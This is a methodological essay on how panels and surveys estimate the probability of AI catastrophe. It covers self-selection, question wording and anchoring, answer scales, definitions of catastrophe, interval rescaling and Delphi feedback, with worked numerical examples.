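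An audience survey suggests how much volunteers' estimates can differ from those of other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event at Harvard University, asked beforehand for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to a similar question. Self-selection probably explains a good part of this roughly tenfold gap, though the paper lists other possible reasons, including different wording, answer brackets and more than two years of AI progress. An audience is also not an expert panel.

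Panellists in the MIT Delphi then selected themselves a second time, by naming their own areas of expertise and rating only those. They don't seem to have been very strict, since the figures in the supplement imply that the average panellist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Those 34 self-declared experts produced one of the panel's five estimates that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

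Saeri and colleagues concede that panellists may be especially worried about their own areas. Someone who thinks a risk is imaginary is unlikely to claim expertise in it. The panel still included at least one sceptic. The organisers circulated a comment on AI systems pursuing their own goals from a panellist who doubted that any existing tool could form goals.

The panel was also narrow in where its members came from and where they worked. Of the 211 panellists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, 17 people were from Asia and two were from Africa. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and only nine at frontier AI companies, whose staff can see the most capable models before anyone else.

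Many panellists are also co-authors of the study. The paper has 188 authors, five of whom made up the core research team. Co-authorship gives busy people a reason to take part, but it may appeal most to those who want their name on a paper about AI risk. Malcolm Murray, first author of the SaferAI studies, is also one of the 188. The field is small, and agreement between two panels is weaker evidence when they draw on the same circle of people.

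### How far self-selection can move an estimate

Suppose a field has 100 experts. Twenty of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and the other eighty put it at 1%. The organisers invite all of them. The twenty worried experts are keener to take part, so 40% of them accept, compared with 10% of the rest. That gives a panel of eight worried experts and eight others. Now suppose that six of the worried panellists say they are qualified to rate this risk, but only two of the others do.

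| | Say 20% | Say 1% | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 20 | 80 | 4.8% |
| Those who accept | 8 | 8 | 10.5% |
| Those who rate the risk | 6 | 2 | about 15% |

The estimate has more than tripled, although nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly. The first step, from 4.8% to 10.5%, follows a general rule:

panel mean − field mean = (1 − response rate) × (mean of those who accept − mean of those who don't)

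Here the response rate is 16%, and the 84 people who don't take part would have given a mean of 3.7%. The panel's error is therefore 0.84 × (10.5 − 3.7), or 5.7 percentage points. A low response rate causes no error if the people who decline have the same views on average as those who accept, because the second factor is then zero. Organisers know the response rate among the people they invited directly, but they rarely know the difference in views.

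A larger panel does not help. If the organisers invited 10,000 experts from a field with the same mix of opinions, they would get 1,600 panellists and the same 10.5% estimate, with a much narrower confidence interval. The interval that Saeri and colleagues give for dangerous capabilities also does not account for the people who stayed away. The median is not reliable either. In the example, the field's median is 1%, but the panel is evenly split, so one extra panellist could make its median either 1% or 20%.

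Selection can also lower an estimate. Staff at AI companies may decline to take part because of confidentiality rules, and some of them may know about dangerous capabilities that outsiders have not seen. People who are nearly certain of a catastrophe may also decline because other work seems more urgent. Still, when people volunteer for a study with "risk" in its title, selection seems more likely to raise the estimate.

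Organisers can look for signs of selection if they record how each panellist joined. If self-nominated panellists give much higher estimates than those who were invited, people who are eager to take part are probably also more worried. Organisers can also ask every panellist to give a quick estimate of each risk and rate how well they know the subject. That would show whether the people who claim expertise in a risk are more worried about it than the other panellists.

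### Whether concern reflects knowledge

The whole field's mean, treated so far as the right answer, may be wrong. If the twenty worried experts in the example are worried because they have studied the question, and the true chance is close to 20%, then the lopsided panel's 10.5% is closer to the truth than the field's 4.8%. A representative panel shows what the field believes, but most of the field may never have thought about the question.

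Field's survey gives this objection some support. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academic researchers averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

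Familiarity and concern go together in these results, but familiarity may not cause concern, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The link is also fairly weak in places. The correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The survey also has the same problem as the panels, since nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply. At most about ten of those who did were safety researchers, mainly from one fellowship programme.

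Field tried to test the effect of the arguments directly by giving respondents one of four short texts at random. One was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the dangers of advanced AI. Another, a magazine article that didn't discuss extinction, served as the baseline. None of the texts shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount. This is only weak evidence that ignorance of the arguments isn't the main reason for scepticism, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, which could easily have missed a moderate effect.

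Panelists' knowledge of machine learning matters as well as their knowledge of the arguments, and the safety researchers in Field's sample were slightly less familiar than the others with its standard concepts. People who have read the same few books and papers may also share the same mistakes, and a panel of them could agree because of those mistakes.

Concern extends beyond people who volunteer for studies of AI risk. Grace and colleagues asked a much broader group about AI in general, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Recruitment alone is therefore unlikely to explain the MIT panel's worries, though it could still have raised the panel's numbers by a factor of two or three.

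A government should decide what a panel is for before choosing its members. If it wants to know what AI researchers think, it needs a representative sample of them. If it wants the best available estimate of the risk, it should look for informed people who disagree, and it should not present the average of their estimates as the view of the profession.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most useful precaution is a defined sampling frame, which is a list of everyone eligible, drawn up by a fixed rule before anyone replies. For their list, Grace and colleagues used authors who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. Anyone can check such a rule, and because the organisers know who is on the list, they can compare those who answered with those who didn't by country, employer or number of publications. The exact boundary may matter less than expected,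 since Grace and colleagues report that expanding from two conferences in 2022 to six venues had no notable effect on opinion. But a list of AI authors includes few virologists or diplomats, and having a sampling frame does not make people more likely to answer.

A fixed panel makes it easier to compare estimates over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts questions to the same experts repeatedly. As long as few of them leave, a rise in their average comes from individuals changing their answers, not from different people replying. But any bias in the original choice of members remains in every round.

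Quotas reserve places for certain groups, such as a minimum number of people from each region or profession. Saeri and colleagues tried to recruit a diverse panel but ended up with only two people from Africa and three from Latin America, which suggests that trying is not enough without fixed numbers. Region may well matter, since respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task eleven years earlier than the others did. They would not necessarily give higher estimates of risk, however. A quota of ten biologists also cannot ensure that the ten who accept are typical of their profession.

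Organisers whose main worry is a one-sided panel could set a quota for opinion, for example by recruiting equal numbers of people who have publicly argued that AI risk is high and people who have publicly argued that it is low. The discussion would then include both sides' arguments. But the panel's average estimate would mean very little, because it would depend on the balance the organisers chose.

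Reweighting adjusts the estimate after the panellists have answered. In the worked example, the organisers could count each worried panellist as 0.4 of a person and each of the others as 1.6, which would restore the field's mean of 4.8%. But they can do this only if they know from some other source that worried experts make up 20% of the field, and no register of experts records how worried they are. They could reweight by region or employer instead, but if worry is unrelated to region, reweighting by region leaves the estimate at 10.5%. Reweighting can also give a few people a great deal of weight. In the MIT panel, two panellists would have to represent all of Africa. Saeri and colleagues mention reweighting only as future work.

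A short survey of the people who declined deals with the problem most directly, because it measures the missing quantity in the rule above. Suppose the organisers in the example pick 28 of the 84 absentees at random and get an estimate from all of them. About four should say 20% and 24 should say 1%, for a mean of 3.7%. Weighting participants and absentees by their numbers gives an overall mean of 0.16 × 10.5% + 0.84 × 3.7% = 4.8%.

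Experts who decline a survey tend to keep declining when asked again. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey that asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence. They suspected that sceptics had stayed away, and had some reason to, since the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from those who had not answered and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the mean of their group, where sceptics would be expected to give later dates. But three people who answered after a personal appeal are poor evidence about the 25 who still did not.

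Organisers might do better to ask for a single number in the invitation, before mentioning the workload. People who decline could then still answer in under a minute. The XPT's application form was a step in this direction, since it collected applicants' views before the tournament began. Its organisers could use those answers to compare applicants who took part with those who didn't, though not with people who never applied.

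Mixed panels bring together people with different kinds of knowledge, which seems right for a question as broad as AI catastrophe. But if the organisers combine the answers into one figure, that figure can depend on how many people of each kind happened to accept the invitation. Suppose every specialist gives the XPT specialists' median of 3% for extinction from AI, and every superforecaster gives 0.38%. A panel with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1.7%. With four specialists for every superforecaster the mean is 2.5%, and with the proportions reversed it is 0.9%.

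The XPT's organisers avoided this by publishing separate figures for the two groups, and other organisers should do the same. Field's results show how a pooled figure can hide disagreement between groups. The average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, close to neutral, although safety researchers firmly disagreed with the statement and people in industry leaned towards agreeing.

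Organisers can report separate figures for each group only if each group has enough people. The MIT panel had nine members from frontier AI companies. If they claimed expertise as often as the other members, only about three of them would rate each risk, and a reader who knew the field might guess who they were. Organisers should therefore choose a few groups before recruiting, such as AI researchers, risk specialists and domain specialists, and keep inviting people until each group is large enough to report. They can also publish the panel's estimate with and without the self-nominated members, which takes almost no extra work.

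## Wording the questions and the answer scale

Even a well-chosen panel can give very different answers to what looks like the same question. People's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen (anchoring), and people also use the answer scale to judge what a normal answer would be. These effects may move the estimate for a fairly likely event by a few percentage points, but for a rare event, a change of wording can change the estimate by a factor of thousands.

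### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also put the XPT's extinction questions to the public. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the results in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. The participants, 912 college graduates according to the tournament's report, signed up through the survey platform Prolific. They first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

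The Institute then gave the same group a different questionnaire, which listed the probabilities of ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Lower by a factor of |
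|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that believed the higher estimate would have few more urgent problems, but if it believed the lower one, it could reasonably spend its money on road safety instead.

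In its second questionnaire, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages and also added a list of examples, some of them extremely unlikely. Either change, or both, could have lowered the answers. A reader commenting on the Institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the two effects. One group would see the same rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would answer in odds after seeing only everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

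The form of a ratio has some effect of its own. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its chance is written as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200". But this effect probably doesn't explain a factor of 600,000, and the examples seem a more likely cause. Both new medians are only slightly below the chance of a newborn becoming president. When the Institute later repeated the exercise without its rarest example, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they may be badly calibrated or may just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

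Percentages can distort answers in the opposite direction, because the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Rethink Priorities (2024) found that the most common answer in an earlier survey of the US public about extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Some of those who answered 1% may have meant one in a million. Karger also recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and put the probability at about 15%.

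The ratio between the public's estimates of the two risks changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. If this holds more widely, panels could be much better at judging which of two rare risks is larger than at estimating the size of either, but two medians from one survey are weak evidence for that.

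Nobody yet knows whether the XPT's forecasters would have reacted the same way. As of September 2024, the Institute had not tried the second questionnaire on experts or superforecasters. A staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems right, but a smaller effect could still be very large. Another commenter imagined the superforecasters' estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the specialists' 3% about 1 in 330,000, which would nearly eliminate the tournament's best-known disagreement.

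In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true answer. By September 2024, the Institute was running a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on unlikely events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Early forecasts from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether this result would hold up.

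Precision at this end of the scale also matters for policy. According to the Institute, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, regulators should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. A reader replied that forecasters probably overstate such small chances more often than they understate them, because people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% and so tend to write 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, the panel's figure already includes an unintended safety margin. But the public survey that listed rare events shows that organisers can also push answers down, so it isn't safe to assume this margin exists in every questionnaire.

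### A baseline in the question

The question in SaferAI's pilot study included a possible anchor. Murray and colleagues gave the panellists a baseline of 25% for the criminal group's chance of creating malware without AI. The seven panellists estimated the chance with help from an AI model that could solve only the easiest of the five tasks, which had taken the fastest human team seven minutes. Their first answers were 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 75%. (The panellist who answered 75% changed it to 30% after the discussion.) Hardly anyone can judge a criminal's prospects to within half a percentage point, so the person who wrote 25.5% almost certainly started from 25% and added a little.

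That may have been the right thing to do. Anyone who trusts the forecasters behind the baseline, and thinks that such a weak model adds almost nothing, should answer just above the baseline. The panellist who wrote 27% reasoned that an attacker with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that the task tested. But someone who stayed near the number on the page without thinking about the task could also have written 27%. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether panellists were anchoring or making sound use of a base rate.

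Organisers could better distinguish anchoring from learning by asking all panellists for their own baseline before showing them the forecasters' figure. If a panellist first says 60%, then sees 25% and answers 27%, the organisers can ask what persuaded them. A good reason would suggest that they had learned something, while the lack of one would suggest anchoring. Giving half the panel a baseline of 10% would not be enough to distinguish the two, because sensible panellists would move their answers along with the baseline, just as anchored ones would.

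The baseline also affects how large AI's effect looks. Suppose panellists tend to add five percentage points to whatever number the organisers supply. Their estimates would then imply that AI multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 1.2 if the baseline is 25%, and by 1.5 if it is 10%. In SaferAI's full model, a bad baseline would carry through to the final estimate of harm.

The order of the tasks raises a similar problem. The organisers presented them from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. One panellist's first answers for the first four tasks were 27%, 42%, 50% and 60%. Good judgment would also produce a rising series, since a model that can solve harder tasks should be more useful to a criminal. At least two panellists were judging the tasks rather than just raising their estimate each time. From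 the second task to the third, one lowered their first answer from 55% to 40% and the other from 35% to 30%. The first of them explained that the third task was more tedious than creative.

To measure the upward pull, the organisers would have to give different people the tasks in different orders. That is difficult when a group discusses each task before moving on to the next, so the organisers would need to collect everyone's private estimates for all five tasks before any discussion.

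Question order can also lower an estimate. Research has found that people judge an outcome to be less likely once they have learned the probability of each pathway to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) re-examined this research in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A panel of nine might contain one such person or none. Organisers who want both an overall probability of catastrophe and separate figures for pathways such as epidemics and cyberattacks would therefore do well to ask for the overall figure first, or to vary the order between panellists.

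Leaving numbers out of the question also has a drawback. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of their "pragmatic mitigations" scenario short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, might have become an anchor. They acknowledge that, as a result, panellists may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured a few voluntary audits and another a strict licensing law, so it is hard to tell which policies the panel's lower estimates for this scenario are conditional on.

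### Dividing 100 points among five levels

The MIT Delphi panellists saw no baseline, but the answer format may have suggested one. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among the five levels of harm might give each level 20. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert opinion into probabilities, lists this tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories as one of the main biases to watch for. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the probability people give an outcome then depends on how the organisers have divided up the possibilities.

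Few experts would split their points exactly evenly. A more realistic picture is that they start from an even split and do not move far enough away from it. If w is the weight that the even split keeps and n is the number of levels, then:

stated probability = (1 − w) × believed probability + w / n

Suppose a panellist believes that a catastrophe has a 1% chance but gives 20% weight to an even split over five levels. The panellist will state a probability of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. Other beliefs give the following results.

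| Believed chance of catastrophe | Stated chance |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 36% |

The 20% weight is invented, so this is an illustration and not a finding about the MIT panel. It shows that the distortion would be worst for low probabilities. Two panellists whose beliefs differ by a factor of 100 (0.01% and 1%) would give almost the same answer, while a belief near 20% would be reported almost unchanged. If every MIT panellist had answered this way, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be almost unaffected, but a reported 5% would correspond to a belief of only 1.25%.

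All 24 of the panel's estimates were at least 5%, even with precautions in place. Partition dependence would produce this result, but so would sincere worry about every risk. There is slight evidence for partition dependence, because the 24 risks seem to include harm to AI systems themselves, for which the scale had no column. Saeri and colleagues told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. People who don't know how to apply a scale have good reason to spread their points across it.

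Organisers could test for the effect by varying the number of levels. Half the panel would get the original five and the other half six, with the catastrophic level split into "1 million to 100 million deaths" and "over 100 million". The split shouldn't change the total chance of a catastrophe. But with the same 20% weight and a believed chance of 1%, the total would rise from 4.8% to about 7.5%, because two of the six levels are now catastrophic. The interval around the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is nearly ten points wide, so a difference of 2.7 points would be undetectable for a single risk, though it might be detectable in the average over all 24 risks.

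A plain yes-or-no question would not obviously fix the problem, since an even split between yes and no puts 50% on each. With the same 20% weight on the even split, someone who believed the probability was 1% would answer 10.8%. People may be less drawn to an even split when the question is simple, but someone would have to test that.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The MIT panel's definition of a catastrophe was much looser than the XPT's, which required the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. On the MIT scale, a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" counted as a catastrophe. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, damage to infrastructure, and harm to democratic norms and privacy.

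The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities covers any of these, so it is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths. The scale treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. US federal agencies use values on the order of a hundred times higher when they weigh safety rules against their cost. The implied value also changes along the scale. The upper limits of the "severe" level are a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the "substantial" level, they are 99 casualties and $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. A purely financial disaster therefore reaches the upper levels far more easily than one that kills people.

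A risk may reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe without any single disaster if a panellist adds up its damage over the study's five years. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot tests, partly because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Even without growth, such a risk would have caused more than $50 billion of damage over the five years, and an average of $20 billion a year would have reached the new threshold. A panellist who was thinking of a single event would have given a much lower probability.

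When the team raised the threshold for "catastrophic", it also left a gap in the scale, because it did not raise the upper limit of "severe". "Severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Panellists who expected such a loss had to round it up or down, and those who rounded up made catastrophe look more likely.

Intangible harms are even harder to place on the same scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line, which could change the headline count of 18 risks out of 24.

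These definitions complicate any comparison with other forecasts. In their main text, Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's judgments as broadly consistent, within an order of magnitude, with estimates from forecasting platforms. That description does not fit the tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% in their footnote. A probability of 5% is about 14 times the top of that range, and the panel's highest estimate is about 60 times the top.

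The acknowledged difference in death thresholds could by itself explain a gap of that size. Suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a catastrophe about a quarter as likely. An event with a 21.5% chance of killing a million people would then have about a 0.4% chance of killing 800 million, so the MIT panel and the tournament forecasters might hold much the same beliefs.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, asked a question that is much easier to interpret. Seven of its members estimated the chance that various catastrophes would cause more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten. The MIT panel used the same threshold for deaths, but Samotsvety's question doesn't count financial losses or add up smaller harms over several years. An AI-invented biological weapon used during a third world war would count under every heading it fits, so readers still can't add the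 estimates together.

### Ranges that fall below zero

In the IDEA protocol, panellists give bounds before a best guess so that they do not anchor on the guess. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (Olson, Twardy and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues as evidence that asking for lowest, highest and best estimates produces more accurate judgments than other formats.

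They then tried the three estimates in a prediction market on world events, where the current market estimate is an obvious anchor. Some forecasters had to enter all three figures before they could see the market's history. The experiment did not reveal an anchoring bias, so the format had little anchoring to remove in that setting. The stronger reason to use it on an AI panel is that the range shows the organisers how unsure each person is.

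For rare events, the trouble starts when the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. Take a panellist whose best guess is 5%, with a range of 1% to 12% and 60% confidence. To stretch this to 90%, IDEA's linear rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5:

lower bound = 5 − (5 − 1) × 1.5 = −1%

upper bound = 5 + (12 − 5) × 1.5 = 15.5%

A probability of −1% is meaningless. With these confidence levels, the rule gives a negative lower bound whenever the panellist's lowest value is less than a third of the best guess. That will be common in estimates of rare events, where a careful person may well think the true value could be a tenth of their best guess.

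The protocol's guide leaves out the confidence question for the probability of a single event, so organisers who follow it closely will avoid the problem in that case. It can still arise when the quantity is itself a percentage, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Replacing −1% with zero gives a possible value, but it implies that the panellist thought the event might be impossible, which they never suggested.

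A better method is to stretch the range in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a best guess of 5% and a range of 1% to 12%, the odds are about 0.053 for the best guess, 0.010 for the lower figure and 0.136 for the upper. The best guess's odds are 5.2 times the lower odds, and the upper odds are 2.6 times the best guess's. Raising both ratios to the power of 1.5 gives about 11.9 and 4.2. Dividing the best guess's odds by 11.9 and multiplying them by 4.2 then gives a range of about 0.4% to 18%. The range always stays between 0% and 100%, and the method measures the distance between small probabilities by how many times likelier one is than the other.

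The new range is still an assumption about what the panellist believes, so the organisers should show it to the panellist and ask whether it looks right. Asking everyone for a 90% range from the start would avoid the arithmetic, though people tend to make such ranges too narrow.

### Choosing among the remedies

Randomising the format is the most informative remedy, because it measures the size of the problem. The organisers give each half of the panel a different version of a question and publish both results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked each respondent either for the probability of an outcome by a fixed date or for the date by which it would reach a fixed probability.

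The same survey shows how little help respondents may get with small numbers. Its instructions for the fixed-date questions explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, but describe every probability between 0% and 50%, whether one in a million or 49%, as "more likely not to occur than to occur".

A panel the size of MIT's could easily be split in half, but SaferAI's panels of seven and nine were too small. In a small panel, each person can answer the most important question twice, a few days apart, once as a percentage and once as 1 in X. If someone answers 2% and later 1 in 100,000, the organisers can show them both figures and ask which one they stand by. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's research plans suggested a similar check between questions. If a forecaster puts all biological extinction risk at 1% and the part from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the organisers can point out that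 this attributes 80% of the total to natural pandemics.

The same reader proposed first asking for the order of magnitude, such as whether the chance falls in the 1–10% band or the 0.1–1% band. Each step on this logarithmic scale makes the event ten times less likely, so small probabilities get as much room as large ones, unlike on a scale from 0% to 100%. But an even spread over the options is a danger here too. A menu that runs down to 1 in 100 million has its middle near 1 in 10,000, and people without a firm view may settle there. Organisers should at least try menus of different lengths before they trust the answers.

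Reference events can help when people know something about the subject but can't put a number on it. During the podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger says that nobody yet knows whether reference events help on average. Lightning is also a better guide to bee stings than to AI. If organisers do use reference events, they should include likely events as well as rare ones and give different panellists different lists, so that they can spot answers that merely follow the end of the list.

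In almost every study, it seems worth asking separate questions about deaths, money and political harm, and using several cut-offs for deaths. The XPT's questions went from the death of 10% of humanity straight to extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A reader pointed out that this requires the death of about 99.9999% of the population, and guessed that many forecasters who answered the extinction question were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. Asking for the chance of at least a million deaths, at least 100 million, at least 99% of humanity and then extinction would make the difference clear. Organisers could also check the answers for mistakes, because the probability can't increase as the number of deaths rises. The extra questions would make the questionnaire longer, though, and the MIT panel already had 24 risks to assess.

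Pilot tests take little effort and catch faults that analysis cannot repair later. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using the severity scale, and learned that the $10 billion threshold was too low. A second round with the corrected scale might have caught the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. During the workshop, SaferAI's participants asked how strong the target's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Two or three outsiders reading the questions a week earlier would probably have asked the same things, while there was still time to add the answers to the scenario.

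## Running feedback and discussion

After panellists answer the questions privately, the organisers of a Delphi or IDEA study show them how the others answered and let them revise. The revised answers are usually closer together, and they may also be closer to the truth. But panellists can also converge because they dislike standing out, or agree from the start because they have all made the same mistake. That kind of agreement is a false consensus when someone reads it as evidence of accuracy.

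### How answers converge without improving

Suppose that every panellist, after seeing the feedback, moves a share w of the way towards the group's mean:

new answer = old answer + w × (group mean − old answer)

If each panellist moves a fraction w of the way toward the panel's mean, the gap between any two of them is multiplied by 1 − w, but the mean and its error don't change. For example, five panellists who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30% have a mean of 10%. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the answers become 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 20%, and the mean is still 10%. After three such rounds, all five answers lie between 9% and 12.5%. If the right figure is 1%, the mean is nine percentage points too high throughout, but the narrower spread makes the panel look far more certain.

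Delphi organisers usually feed back the median instead, which is 6% in this example. If everyone moves halfway towards it, the answers become 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 18%. The median doesn't change, but the mean falls from 10% to 8%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk. Estimates of rare catastrophes often include many low answers and a few very high ones, so feeding back the median tends to lower a panel's mean. Feeding back the mean tends to raise the median, which rose from 6% to 8% in the first version of the example. Organisers who feed back one kind of average and report the other could easily mistake these shifts for learning.

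Feedback can help because panellists don't all move towards the group by the same proportion. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) divided people into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. When the less accurate people move towards the group and the more accurate people stay put, the group's mean usually improves.

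In the example, suppose the three panellists with the lowest estimates hold out and the other two move halfway to the mean of 10%. The answers are then 2%, 4%, 6%, 9% and 20%, and the mean falls to 8.2%. This brings the mean closer to the right figure if that figure is 4%, but takes it further away if it is 30%. Refusing to change an answer is probably a sign of knowledge when the question is how many telephones there are in Africa, but panellists who hold out on AI risk may do so either because they know something or because they have defended their estimate in public for ten years.

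### Experiments on feedback

Dalkey's evidence comes from experiments that RAND ran in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, who answered almanac questions. After the students saw the median and quartiles of the first answers, 89 group medians became more accurate, 51 became less accurate and 80 stayed the same. So 64% of the medians that changed improved. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse.

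The answers converged much more than they improved, however. Dalkey found that how far people moved depended on their first answer's distance from both the median and the truth, but the "pull of the median" was much stronger. Before the feedback, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of answers, although the spread was a poor guide to the error on any single question (the correlation was only 0.26). After the feedback, the same spread went with a larger error. Readers should therefore give more weight to agreement in the first round than to agreement in the last.

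Later reviews disagree about how well the Delphi method works. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reported that Delphi groups beat a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi groups also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Woudenberg had found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, conveyed through the statistical feedback.

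The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. A count of wins doesn't show how large the wins were, and a panel's median can improve slightly even when most of the agreement comes from conformity, which is roughly what Dalkey observed. Both reviews also depend on experiments that may resemble real panels only loosely. Rowe, Wright and Bolger argue in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* (1991) that typical laboratory Delphis differ in important ways from the original idea, for example because the experimenters do not control how much the panellists know.

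If panelists copy the median, organisers can show them reasons as well, but experiments give only modest support for doing so. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group had to give reasons, which the organisers summarised for everyone before the third round, while a control group saw only the statistics. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate. But students guessing at almanac figures may have had few good reasons to exchange, while a virologist and a security engineer on an AI panel should have plenty.

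Rowe and Wright (1996) got a more encouraging result in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*. They compared people who simply answered again, people who saw the group's statistics and people who saw other members' reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were usually for the better.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online to answer yes or no to ten questions about events in the near future. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, always chosen so that two-thirds contradicted the person's own. People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and about as often for the worse as for the better. People who scored high on a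 test of open-minded thinking changed more often.

The answer format probably explains part of why Dalkey's students moved toward the median so readily while these people hardly moved. Someone who has estimated a number can shift it a little, but someone who has answered "yes" must either keep the answer or reverse it. Probabilities of catastrophe are numbers, so an AI panel may behave more like Dalkey's students.

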